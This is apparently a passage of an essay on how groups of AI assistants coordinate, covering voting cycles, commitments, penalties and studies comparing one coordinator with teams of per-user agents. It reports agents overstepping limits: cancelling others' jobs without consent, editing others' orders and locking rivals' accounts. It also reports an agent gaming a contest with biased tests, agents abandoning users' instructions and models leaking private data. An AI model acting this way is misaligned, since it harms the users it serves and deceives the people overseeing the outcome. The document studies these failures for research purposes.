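Majority voting fails the first condition. Giving each option 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second avoids cycles but fails the third. On the trip, every option gets 3 points. If B learns something bad about the car and moves it below the flight, the flight gets 4 points, the train 3 and the car 2. The flight now beats the train, although nobody has changed which of those two they prefer. Agents using this rule might have to replan because of news about an option they were not going to choose.

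Adding up the worth each agent assigns to an option avoids this problem because changing the car's worth doesn't affect the totals for the flight and the train. Arrow's theorem doesn't cover this method, since it uses more than rankings. The drawback, again, is that it requires comparing one agent's points with another's.

Cycles can include many more options when the options vary continuously, as departure times and prices do. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) covers options with at least two such dimensions, where each voter prefers the option closest to their own ideal point. Unless some option is unbeaten, which is rare, a chain of majority votes can lead from any option to any other. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extends this result to almost any continuous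 preferences, provided that no two voters' preferences coincide locally.

The chain can even end at an option that is worse for everybody. For example, suppose the three colleagues start with an equal split of a $90 refund, and each cares only about their own share.

| | A | B | C | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $30 | $30 | $30 | |
| First proposal | $0 | $31 | $31 | B and C |
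| Second proposal | $1 | $0 | $32 | A and C |
| Third proposal | $2 | $1 | $0 | A and B |

In three votes, the colleagues have thrown away $87.

Real committees rarely do this badly. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) explains that a manipulator can succeed only if they know everyone's preferences and the voters act on tiny differences without looking ahead. The existing arrangement also can't come last in the voting, because all three colleagues would then reject the final proposal and keep their $30.

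In the trip example, putting the current booking last on the agenda would protect it in a full round of voting, but only if the agents didn't look ahead. This order wouldn't protect a booked train if someone left an option off the agenda, because the flight would still beat the train in a direct vote.

Feld and colleagues also find that majority votes tend to move the group towards the centre. They measure this with the "yolk", which for three voters is the largest circle that fits inside the triangle formed by their ideal points. The smaller the yolk, the longer or more erratic a chain of votes must be to lead away from the centre. When colleagues' ideal trips lie almost on a straight line, the yolk is small, so cycles are unlikely to take the group far from the centre.

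### When somebody joins or leaves

Adding up worths doesn't produce cycles, but the result depends on whose worths the group adds. If B drops out, the train falls from first place to last, with totals of 12.0 for the flight, 11.6 for the car and 10.4 for the train.

The group's best plan ranked first only because B liked it so much. A and C both prefer the flight, so once B leaves, the group is left with a plan that neither remaining traveller wants. Bargaining has the same problem. With a disagreement point of 0, the product of A's and C's worths is highest for the flight, at 35.0, compared with 31.1 for the car and 24.5 for the train.

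New members can also change the result. Adding a fourth colleague with C's weights would move the car to first place, just as doubling C's points did. This could tempt C's stakeholder to send two assistants, which is much easier than finding another colleague, so the group should count stakeholders rather than agents.

It is less clear whether B's preferences should stop counting after B drops out. The choice of vehicle no longer matters to B's stakeholder if they wanted a comfortable seat, but it still matters if they care about emissions, which the flight produces whether or not B is on it. The group would benefit from deciding in advance whether people's preferences count because they are travelling or because they care about the result.

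### When some members are more patient

Suppose two stakeholders share a travel credit. They can spend it at time 1, when it will be worth 10 points to each, or save it until time 2, when it will be worth 15. Each stakeholder multiplies a benefit by a discount factor for each period of delay. This factor is 0.9 for the patient stakeholder and 0.3 for the impatient one. The group averages their valuations.

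| | 10 at time 1 | 15 at time 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Seen from time 0: patient | 9.0 | 12.15 |
| Seen from time 0: impatient | 3.0 | 1.35 |
| **Average at time 0** | **6.0** | **6.75** |
| Seen from time 1: patient | 10.0 | 13.5 |
| Seen from time 1: impatient | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| **Average at time 1** | **10.0** | **9.0** |

At time 0 the group plans to wait, but at time 1 it spends the credit. Neither stakeholder has changed their mind. At time 0, the impatient stakeholder cares so little about either date that the patient one's preference determines the group's plan, but by time 1 the impatient one cares enough to change the group's choice.

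Jackson and Yariv prove in *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011, final version 2015) that this is a general problem. If members value benefits alike but have different discount factors, any weighted sum of their utilities is biased towards the present, as long as at least two members who differ in patience have positive weights. Any other way of combining utilities is also time-inconsistent if it respects unanimous preferences and doesn't simply follow one member.

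The obvious fix, giving the group one discount factor of its own, can override a unanimous preference. Jackson and Yariv showed why in a 2012 talk. To illustrate their example with numbers, suppose one plan pays 1, 1 and 1 over three periods, and another pays 1.1, 0.4 and 1.6. One member cares only about the first period and prefers the second plan, by 1.1 to 1. The other cares equally about all three periods and also prefers the second plan, by 3.1 to 3. But if the group uses the average of their discount factors, 0.5, it values the first plan at 1.75 and the second at 1.70.

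Jackson and Yariv also had people in a laboratory choose payments for groups whose members differed in patience. About three quarters of these planners showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that the planners made only one-off choices, so the experiment didn't test whether they would abandon a plan once it was under way. Millner and Heal also point out that the theorem assumes the group judges the future the same way at every date. A group can keep to its plan if it gives up this assumption and multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor after every period.

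For the travel credit, the weights start out equal and become 0.75 and 0.25 at time 1. Spending the credit then scores 10, while waiting scores

15 × (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3) = 11.25

The group is consistent and waits, as planned. However, after five periods the patient stakeholder has 99.6% of the weight, so the impatient stakeholder has almost no say.

Pitis proves a similar result for AI agents that serve several objectives or people. Designers usually use Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. If the objectives have different discount factors, no Markovian reward that combines them can both meet Harsanyi's premises and make the agent stick to its own plans.

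Pitis illustrates this with an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two objectives gives the following values.

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Always play | 1.00 |

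The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. The next day the table is the same, so it plays again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst of the four plans.

Making the reward depend on history solves this. After a day of play, the agent multiplies play's weight by 0.5 and work's by 0.9. Playing for one more day now scores 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, and starting work scores 2.70, so the agent works. It only needs to remember one extra number per objective, not everything it has done.

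Whether a group should be consistent in this way depends partly on who its members are. Millner and Heal imagine identical twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who ignored the past would give Ada some of Bertha's savings. Most people would probably find that unfair, so Millner and Heal think consistency makes sense for a fixed group.

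They contrast this with a country that decides in each generation how much oil to extract. Later citizens never agreed to the first generation's plan, and their own views on how much to save will shape what they do. A standing committee of assistants whose stakeholders come and go has some of the same difficulty.

### When a stakeholder's priorities change

Suppose C's employer cuts the travel budget after A has reserved the train seats. C's weight on cost rises from 0.6 to 0.7, and its other two weights fall to 0.15 each. The train is now worth 2.7 to C and the car 8.05, so the group totals are 17.1 for the train and 17.65 for the car. The car's total exceeds the train's once C's weight on cost passes about 0.66.

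Such a small change could easily be a mistake. *The Deterministic Horizon* argued that a language model may report different rankings when its prompt changes. If C's assistant estimates the weight at 0.6 on Monday and 0.7 on Tuesday, the group's favourite vehicle changes even though C's stakeholder hasn't changed their mind. The assistant should check with its stakeholder before it asks everyone else to replan.

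### How the plan breaks down

The most obvious failure is cycling through the same plans, but a group can also stop partway through a plan. A might pay a deposit on train seats before the budget cut, and B might pay one on a car after it. If the employer then reverses the cut, the group has paid deposits on two journeys without completing either.

Scoring each option from the present state offers some protection, but only after the colleagues have spent money on one of the options. Once they have bought nonrefundable train tickets, taking the train costs nothing more, while the car still costs its full price.

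Agents can also act on different versions of the group preference. Suppose B cancels and tells only A. A books two plane seats because the flight now has the highest total, while C buys three train tickets. Each has correctly followed the group preference it knows about.

Better communication reduces this risk but can't remove it. Jennings's influential 1993 review, *Commitments and conventions*, gives the example of a team searching for an object. When one agent finds it, the others keep looking until the message reaches them.

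A possible change can do damage even if it never happens. Suppose B could sign the colleagues up for a rail discount, which would take 1 point of effort from B now and make the train worth 1.5 points more to each of them. B gains only if the chance that they will take the train is above two thirds. For the group as a whole, the extra 4.5 points would justify the effort at any chance above 22%. If B thinks the chance is 50%, it will refuse, even though the discount would be well worth the effort for the group.

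### Commitments, and reasons to drop them

Jennings argues that all coordination comes down to commitments and conventions. A commitment is a pledge to do something. A convention specifies when an agent should reconsider the pledge and what it should do next. One of his examples, which builds on work by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, lets an agent drop a commitment for three reasons:

- The agent has achieved the goal.
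- The goal has become impossible.
- The reason for pursuing the goal has gone.

The agent must then tell any others whose work depends on it. Those with a weaker interest hear about it only if the communication channel isn't too busy.

This would stop the rebooking loop, because "two of us would now prefer to fly" isn't on the list. It would also make B more willing to arrange the rail discount. If the railway cancelled the train, the commitment would lapse and the agents could plan again.

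Jennings describes 1991 experiments by David Kinny and Michael Georgeff in which "bold" agents that never reconsidered their plans did better than "normal" ones, which did better than "cautious" ones that reconsidered often. However, Jennings adds that a more sophisticated convention for when to reconsider becomes much more valuable when the world changes quickly. These were simple simulated agents, so the ranking may not hold for language models, but constant reconsideration would still leave them less time to act.

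The main danger is that agents can stay committed to a plan that none of them still wants. Suppose B drops out after the three assistants have committed to the train. Jennings's convention for joint commitments requires B to tell the others, who then check whether the plan is still viable. The plan is still viable because the train is running and they still have a meeting to attend. None of the three reasons for dropping the plan applies, so A and C take the train although both would rather fly.

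A fourth reason to switch would fix this. The agents may also switch if everyone still in the group prefers the same alternative. This can't restart the original loop, because each switch in that loop makes one of the three colleagues worse off. But it doesn't help if the members all dislike the plan and want different replacements.

### Paying to withdraw

The group could instead let agents pay to break a commitment. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) proposes contracts that either party can leave at any time by paying the other a penalty. A penalty of zero means no commitment, and a very large one makes the contract binding.

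Contracts can also list what should happen in every possible event, but Sandholm and Lesser argue that the parties may not know what could happen, that the number of combinations of events grows very quickly, and that an agent might lie about an event only it can observe. If the contract instead sets a penalty for leaving, each agent can decide for itself whether new circumstances justify doing so.

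For example, suppose C learns that it could phone in, which would be worth 4 points to its stakeholder, compared with 3.6 for the train. If A and B would each lose 0.1 points from C's absence, a penalty of 0.3 leaves everyone better off. C ends up with 3.7, and A and B receive 0.15 each, which more than covers their loss. A penalty of 0.5 would keep C on the train, even though C would gain more by leaving than the others would lose.

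Penalties also give agents a reason to wait for someone else to leave first. Suppose only A and B are travelling, and both receive invitations worth 1 point more to them than the trip. If A withdraws, A gains 0.4 after a penalty of 0.6, while B receives the penalty, is free to go, and gains 1.6. Each would rather leave than travel but gains more if the other leaves first, so both may wait until departure and end up taking a trip that neither wants.

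Sandholm and Lesser prove that penalties for backing out can still raise both parties' expected payoffs compared with a binding contract, and can enable deals that neither party would otherwise accept. Their model covers two agents with uncertain outside offers, so it doesn't establish the same result for a group of three. *Leveled commitment contracts with myopic and strategic agents* (2000) tested different penalties in simulations of many contracts, and the best penalties were low but above zero.

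Even a low penalty can keep a group on a bad plan. The fee of 0.25 that ended the rebooking loop would also stop A from switching to the flight after B left, because A would gain only 0.2. C would gain 1.4, so C could offer to cover A's fee. The colleagues can waive the fee when everyone agrees if it is a penalty they set themselves, but not if the railway charges it.

Sandholm and Lesser mention that a penalty could also rise over time. If the rebooking fee started at 0.1 and doubled with each switch, the colleagues would complete one lap and then stop at the train, because A would refuse to pay 0.8 for a gain of 0.2. Each of them would have paid 0.7 in total by then, so it is better to start with a high enough fee.

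### Fixed review points

A group can also agree to reconsider its plan only at set times, so that everybody works from the same version between reviews. This is especially useful for agents that can't always reach one another.

Clement and Barrett, in *Shared Activity Coordination*, developed such a system for spacecraft and tested it in a simulation of two Mars rovers and three orbiters. Before a shared activity, the agents enter a "consensus window", in which they stop negotiating and use a simple protocol, such as accepting or rejecting the current proposal. They then enter a "commit window", in which they can no longer change the activity. If three agents can talk only in pairs and at different times, the consensus window has to be long enough for information to reach all three.

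For the trip, the assistants might allow proposals until Wednesday, confirm one on Thursday and pay on Friday. If B dropped out on Friday morning, A and C could still have to take the train. A longer window reduces the risk that agents will act on different plans, but increases the risk that the plan will be out of date.

Scheduled reviews don't prevent procrastination either. Pitis considers letting an agent commit for a fixed number of steps and then restart with its original weights. The agent in the work-and-play example would then play once after every review. This might not matter much with a review every 30 days, but with daily reviews the agent would play every day and never work.

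Pitis suggests a smoother alternative called historical discounting, in which old preferences gradually lose influence. In his example, the agent first wants to play often but comes to prefer playing once every ten days. The weight given to old preferences determines how quickly the agent's behaviour adapts.

| Weight on the past | What the agent does | Value to the first day's planner |
|---|---|---|
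| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 1 | Plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

With a weight of 0.9, the first planner loses only about 3% of the value of its ideal plan, and the group eventually acts on its later preferences. This looks like a good compromise, but it is only one constructed example. A group using this method would still have to decide how much influence its past preferences should have.

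### Requiring a larger majority

Requiring more votes for a change can stop cycles, but the threshold may have to be very high. A two-thirds rule would not stop the cycle for A, B and C, because two votes out of three would still be enough to pass each change.

With three options, requiring more than two thirds of voters to support each switch prevents a cycle. A voter with a consistent ranking cannot support all three switches in a cycle, so each voter must oppose at least one. At least a third of the voters must therefore oppose the same switch. With ten options, the same reasoning gives a threshold above nine tenths. Ten colleagues could have rankings that produce a nine-to-one majority for every switch in a cycle through all ten options.

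Differences in patience can make these rules inconsistent too. Jackson and Yariv prove that every voting rule that never sides with one member against all the others, including supermajority rules, gives inconsistent rankings for some combination of discount factors.

Three colleagues would therefore need unanimity to rule out the rebooking loop by voting alone. But each of the three vehicles is somebody's favourite, so whichever one is booked, somebody would veto a change. If A's assistant were the quickest and booked the flight, B would be stuck with its last choice and the group with the option that has the lowest total. Unanimity makes a bad plan as hard to change as a good one, so the group should require it only after all three have agreed on the first booking.

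## Should each stakeholder have an agent, or one agent serve them all?

Many of the difficulties so far arise because A, B and C are separate agents, which can misreport what a trip is worth, act on different versions of the plan or hold out for a better deal. A coordinator, a single agent that receives all three colleagues' requests and acts for everyone, would avoid many of these problems. Paliskara and colleagues compared coordinators with teams in which each user had a separate agent, giving both the same tasks.

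### A coordinator against a team

In each of four environments, they tested up to five models: two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), two versions of GPT-5.6 (sol and terra) and Qwen3.8-max. In each of the 77 scenarios, several users want different things from a shared resource that can't satisfy them all, but a sensible compromise exists. Any of the models could handle a single user's request, so a poor result points to bad coordination rather than a lack of skill.

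The table gives results for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, in that order, as percentages of the best achievable outcome. The agents in these teams could message each other.

| Shared resource | Measure of success | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute budget | Value of the finished jobs | 64 / 32 | 30 / 12 |
| Merge queue | Value of the code in the release | 92 / 93 | 81 / 78 |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients with timely appointments, and new ones for anyone they displace | 84 / 74 | 71 / 65 |
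| Group order or booking | Orders that respect one user's explicit request | 88 / 75 | 44 / 37 |

The coordinator does better in every row. The researchers also ran "silent" teams, whose agents couldn't message each other. These teams reached only 7% and 2% of the optimum with the compute budget and rarely met the user's request in group orders.

### The compute budget and the merge queue

In the compute-budget scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers each leave an agent in charge of overnight jobs. In one scenario, Nadia has 40 tests that an executive review depends on, Viktor has ten experiments for a paper, Omar has 40 routine checks, and Rosa has a large two-stage job that could wait until Friday. The jobs need 288 million tokens, the units of text that language models process, but the budget is 100 million. An equal split would give Rosa 25 million tokens for a job that needs 90 million,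 and most or all of those tokens would probably be wasted.

The jobs start automatically, so somebody has to stop the less important ones before they use up the budget. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol.

Other agents went too far by cancelling jobs that belonged to other users. Any agent could do this, and the GPT and Qwen agents did it without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with these takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them, so judging a group only by its total score would usually favor takeovers.

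Adding a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, raised the score at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value for the resources they used, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers told every lead to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while they told the coordinator only to "do your best for everyone".

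The merge queue is a similar problem for software developers. Four users each want a change to pass automated tests and be merged into a shared codebase before a release. In the hardest scenario, the changes need 130 minutes on the only test machine, but only 105 are left. The best plan includes a security fix and two other repairs and leaves out a formatting feature.

The coordinators merged changes almost entirely in order of value, but the teams' order matched the value order for only 19% to 49% of pairs. The researchers then told the agents the release manager's priority order. The table shows averages over the three scenarios, again as percentages of the best plan.

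| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 92 | 93 |
| Team | 81 | 78 |
| Team that knows the order | 96 | 83 |
| Same, with an instruction to drop the last change | 81 | 98 |
| Team and lead that know the order | 76 | 83 |
| Same, and the lead drops the last change at once | 97 | 97 |

The setup in the bottom row beats the coordinator with both models. Information about the order was nearly enough for Opus 5, but Sonnet 5 also needed an instruction to give up on the lowest-ranked change. That instruction made Opus 5 worse when there was no lead. The researchers ran these remedies only four or five times per scenario, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

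### The clinic

In the clinic scenarios, between 17 and 52 people phone a fully booked clinic in one morning. An agent that finds an urgent patient has to give them a routine patient's slot in time and find the routine patient another one.

In half of the scenarios, the important facts arrive in separate calls. In one, Dennis Ashfold, who is 77 and takes the blood thinner warfarin, rings to postpone next week's blood test. Over an hour later, his daughter rings about her inhaler and mentions that an emergency dentist has given her father metronidazole, an antibiotic that can dangerously strengthen warfarin's effect. He needs the test today, but neither call alone makes that clear.

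Scattering the facts hurt some teams badly. With GPT-5.6-sol, the team succeeded 92.8% of the time when each patient gave all the facts in one call, close to the coordinator's 96.8%. When the facts were scattered, the team's success rate fell to 56.9%, while the coordinator's fell only to 92.6%.

Opus 5's team, by contrast, trailed the coordinator by 12 to 14 points whether or not the facts were scattered. In 80% of the scattered cases it missed, at least one agent had all the facts by the end of the morning, but no agent booked the patient in time. Opus 5 agents often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment, while Sonnet 5 agents tended to offer advice or a place on the waiting list.

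More conversation didn't help much either. In the runs that both teams completed, Opus 5's silent team succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the team that could send messages. The silent agents could still read shared patient notes, which may have contained most of what they needed to know.

Explicit instructions raised the team's success rate to 95.3% with Opus 5 and 91.8% with Sonnet 5, well above the coordinators. The researchers told every agent not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on facts about a patient even if another caller had provided them, and to book before ending the call. The coordinators didn't receive these instructions, so the result shows that a team can do the job, but not that a team is better.

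The clinic scenarios also favoured the coordinator, because during development the researchers selected scenarios in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed 80% of the time. This was a reasonable way to make sure the tasks were possible, but they didn't select any scenarios for being easy for teams.

### Group orders and bookings

The group bookings are the most similar to the trip. In one scenario, four colleagues share a dinner order with a limit of $92. Darius, who has coeliac disease, left a note saying that two gluten-free side dishes are enough for him and that the others should eat properly first. Following his note brings the order to $91.90. An agent that generously orders him a special main course ignores his request and leaves less money for the others' food.

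The main problem was that messages often arrived too late. The platform delivered them only between an agent's turns, so an agent could place the order while an important message was still waiting. In 94% to 99% of completed orders, an agent had sent the request to whoever placed the order, but it arrived in time in only 47% to 67%. Agents that had seen the request respected it in 56% to 68% of cases, compared with 19% to 36% for those that hadn't.

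Agents also changed each other's choices. Between 65% and 77% of team runs included at least one edit that went against the user's request, and one Sonnet 5 run had 519 such edits. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs, an agent made an unfounded claim about a person. Claude Opus 5 identified these claims, and nobody checked its judgments against those of human reviewers. The study doesn't establish that the edits or the unfounded claims caused the missed requests.

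The researchers tested remedies by rerunning failed orders. Rerunning them unchanged succeeded 45.5% of the time with Opus 5 and 30.3% with Sonnet 5. Letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference. Blocking checkout until the agent had read all its messages raised success to 73.1% with Opus 5 and 62.3% with Sonnet 5.

House rules helped less than coordinators did. In new runs, the researchers told agents not to check out early or change other people's items without asking. Success rose from 44% to 58% with Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% with Sonnet 5, compared with 88% and 75% for the coordinators. Even with the rules, over 90% of the unwanted edits to other people's items came before any message from the owner's agent.

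### What the remedies mean for the four views

A stated priority order works like a group preference. The release manager has already combined the four users' priorities, so the agents don't have to. This supports one part of the first view, that agents that share a ranking can plan together much better than agents without one.

But the study can't show whose ranking is right. Paliskara and colleagues assigned the values used for scoring, and the release manager's order matches those values. A team that scores 97% has done what the experimenters considered most valuable. Owen, whose formatting feature missed the release, might have scored the team differently.

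The researchers checked whether the exact numbers mattered by rescoring the compute-budget and merge-queue runs with 1,000 random sets of values. They got nearly the same results, but every set kept the original priority order, and the dispute between A, B and C is entirely about that order. If an experimenter told the assistants to prefer the train and scored the trip by its total worth to all three people, booking the train would get full marks. The same booking would lose to the car if the trip were scored by its lowest worth to any one of them.

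The takeovers show how the first view differs from bargaining. An agent that cancels a less important job may raise the group's total, but the job's owner hasn't agreed to it. The compute-budget platform let agents cancel jobs without permission, so they had less reason to bargain. Nobody tested a formal vote, but a vote among sixteen Sonnet 5 agents would mean little if only one or two took part.

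The clinic instructions and the checkout block support the fourth view, because neither required the agents to agree on how much each user's wishes should count. The guarantees of social laws also assume that every agent obeys, so it matters that an agent can ignore the house rules in its instructions but can't place an order that the checkout software rejects.

### Separate goals or separate information?

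A team of agents may fail because its users want different things, because the agents have different information, or for both reasons. Some experiments separate these causes by giving every agent the same goal.

When the agents also have the same information, they may not need to negotiate. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026), groups of two to six simulated robots had to travel to different destinations on a grid. The goal was for the last robot to arrive as soon as possible. The robots exchanged their rankings of the destinations once. If two wanted the same destination, each separately named the robot that should have it.

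In one example, robot 1 is 3 steps from destination G and 5 from H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. If robot 1 takes G, robot 2 needs 8 steps to reach H, but if robot 2 takes G, both robots arrive within 5 steps. Robot 1 should therefore give way even though it is closer to G.

Across 8,511 conflicts, five of the seven models named the same robot on the first attempt more than 90% of the time. The two Gemma 4 models did so 96.6% and 99.0% of the time, and the two Llama models only 70.7% and 60.6%. With every model, the robots finished sooner on average than under a fixed rule that gave priority to the lowest-numbered robot.

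The robots knew that they were dealing with copies of the same model, but people's assistants will often be dealing with different models. The robots were also all looking for the same answer. If A, B and C each named the best vehicle for their own stakeholder instead, they would name three different vehicles, however well they predicted one another.

Splitting information among agents makes even a shared goal harder to achieve. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of agents with a single agent that had all the information, using 180 tasks with a common reward. In some tasks, two agents designed a menu, each knowing only some of the ingredients and guests' preferences. In others, three agents divided up work, and a leader made the final decision.

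The single agent did better than the pair in all 28 menu comparisons, which covered seven models with and without mathematical tools. When all the information was numerical, a pair of GPT-5.1 agents without tools scored 95.6 out of 100, and a single agent scored 96.7. When the agents had to work out the guests' preferences from written descriptions, the pair scored 56.0 and the single agent scored 90.7.

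The groups did better in half of the 14 comparisons for dividing up work. With tools, GPT-4.1-mini scored 68.0 as a group and 44.8 alone, mainly because the single agent produced more plans that broke the resource limits and scored zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that discussion gives agents a chance to notice mistakes. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, and the single GPT-5.1 agent beat the group in every comparison. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026) reports a broader experiment with 260 configurations and makes much the same point. These results may understate what the latest models can do, and Wang and colleagues also switched off the models' internal reasoning.

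Agents may also fail to use information they could easily share. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups using the other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

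This can happen even if the travelers agree. If only C's assistant knew that the railway had announced a strike, and it didn't mention the strike or the other assistants didn't take it seriously, all three travelers could end up waiting on a platform.

### Keeping secrets from the other agents

Sometimes agents have good reason not to share what they know. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) had five agents arrange five meetings in turn, each with three participants. Each agent could see only its own user's calendar. It could move existing appointments, but some were more disruptive to move than others, and a few were fixed. A meeting counted only if all three participants put it in the same slot and earlier meetings still matched on everybody's calendar.

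Across 90 tasks, the seven models scheduled between 77% and 93% of their meetings. The researchers compared the penalty for moving appointments with the lowest possible penalty, calculated from all the calendars. To estimate how much each user's agent had revealed, they measured how accurately other agents could guess when that user was busy.

When all appointments were equally burdensome to move, DeepSeek V4 Pro created the least unnecessary burden and spread the burden most evenly, but it also revealed the most information. When some appointments were more burdensome to move than others, GPT-5.4 Mini revealed relatively little but created the most unnecessary burden and spread the burden least evenly. Zou and colleagues explain that an agent that stays silent can protect its user's privacy but leave the other agents without the information they need to share the burden fairly.

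With varying costs, Llama 4 Maverick was an exception to this pattern, since it revealed the least but had the lowest unnecessary cost. However, it scheduled only 77% of its meetings, and failed meetings added nothing to the cost. The agents in each game also used different models, so a model's results depended partly on its partners.

The same conflict arises on the trip if C doesn't want to reveal its employer's travel budget. Without it, A and B can't tell that the train leaves C worse off than anyone else, and they might reasonably suspect C of exaggerating.

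### When the instructions are incompatible

Most users in the study by Paliskara and colleagues could accept a compromise. Anthropic tested a case in which compromise wasn't possible by telling three copies of a model to rewrite the same software in three different programming languages, without telling any of them about the others.

The agents quickly concluded that somebody was obstructing them and began to sabotage each other, locking one another's accounts and writing programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. In the 120 runs with each model, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents mostly ended the conflict by force or didn't end it at all. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of their runs, though sometimes only after one had locked the others out.

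In many successful runs, the agents apologised, removed the harmful code and asked a human to decide. A coordinator that received all three instructions could have asked a human to decide before writing any code. This is a good argument for at least one agent that sees every request, even if it has no authority to choose between them.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents instead agreed to hold a contest and keep the programming language that performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the others stopped following their users' instructions. As with the choice between vetoes on the trip, an agent could choose the result by choosing the rule. The losing agents kept their agreement with each other, but nobody had asked their users whether they would accept the contest.

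### The case against one coordinator

A coordinator has to keep track of more requests, which can make its work worse. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu et al., 2026) tested 26 models with MUSES-Bench, a set of tasks in which one agent serves several users. When the users' instructions conflicted, GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy in carrying them out fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, and Qwen3.5-397B's fell from 92.4% to 82.0%. GLM-5.3 was the best model at arranging meetings, succeeding 80.1% of the time. Larger groups needed more turns and were less likely to get a valid meeting time.

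The researchers then let one organiser speak for all the participants, without changing anybody's availability. The success rate rose by 15 to 32 percentage points for each of the four models they tested. GPT-5.2, for example, improved from 63.0% to 94.4% when the organiser gave everyone's availability at the start. The coordinator apparently found it harder to keep track of who had said what than to find a suitable time.

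Better software may help one agent serve a whole organisation. According to *Org-Agent* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), such an agent must keep track of who made a request, what that person may see, whether a later decision has replaced an earlier one, and whose approval a joint decision needs. The paper's system breaks each job into steps and carries them out in an order that respects these conditions. The paper reports that this improves results on MUSES-Bench, but somebody still has to supply the rules for settling conflicts.

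Privacy is a second concern, because a coordinator holds everyone's private information in one place. In Yang and colleagues' tests, some users tried to get information they had no right to see. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds of conversation. A coordinator could protect privacy by refusing every request, but then it couldn't book the trip. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping people who did have permission.

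Serving people separately didn't always protect their information better. When the researchers removed the other users from the conversation, all four models gave authorised users more help, but only Claude Sonnet 4.5 became better at keeping secrets. The other three became worse. GPT-5.2, which had leaked nothing with the others present, revealed protected information in 32% of cases when it was alone with an attacker.

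The most serious objection to a shared coordinator is that it gives power to whoever sets its weights. Yang and colleagues describe the coordinator's task as maximising a weighted sum of its users' utilities, with weights set from outside. Whoever sets them fills in the fourth row of the table for everybody. On the trip, a coordinator that counted C's worths somewhat more than the others' would book the car. It could truthfully tell A and B that it had considered everyone's preferences, and they could not easily discover the extra weight.

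An assistant can also give some users more weight unintentionally. In another test, the researchers gave the most authority to the user with the most junior job title and told the models to follow authority rather than titles. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, which suggests that it still partly deferred to senior titles. The other three models showed no clear change. Yang and colleagues warn that such systems could reinforce existing inequalities of power and argue that users should be able to contest an assistant's decisions.

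A coordinator also has less reason to reject a joint plan on one person's behalf. If C would do better by phoning in, C's own assistant should refuse the train, but a coordinator that chooses the vehicle with the highest total would still put C on it. This matters especially when the stakeholders work for different organisations, which may not want to trust a coordinator that another organisation controls.

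Separate assistants don't guarantee equal treatment, however. In Anthropic's book-trading experiment, the choice of model affected people's results, so a stakeholder with a better assistant may get a better deal. A single coordinator at least uses the same model for everyone.

Replacing three assistants with one doesn't make the stakeholders honest either. In the compute-budget scenario, Rosa openly says her job can wait until Friday. If she learned that the coordinator favoured urgent work, she might call her job urgent next time. The coordinator would then need some way to discourage exaggeration, just as a group that decides by vote does.

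### Separate assistants and a shared referee

The agents could keep their separate roles but share a small program that enforces the procedure. For the trip, each assistant would still talk to its own stakeholder and could still refuse a bad deal. It would tell the program how much each of the three vehicles was worth to that stakeholder, and the program would apply the rule the colleagues had chosen. The program wouldn't need access to anybody's calendar, messages or reasons.

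This would limit the information available to the referee and make its weights easy to inspect. It would also help with the timing problem, since the program could block payment until every assistant had read the latest messages and confirmed the booking. Paliskara and colleagues tested something similar for group orders, combining the checkout block with notes on individual items and a requirement that each user's agent approve that user's part of the order. With this combination, 78.9% of the failed Opus 5 orders and 72.0% of the failed Sonnet 5 orders succeeded when rerun. These rates are higher than with the checkout block alone, but the difference is small and could be due to chance.

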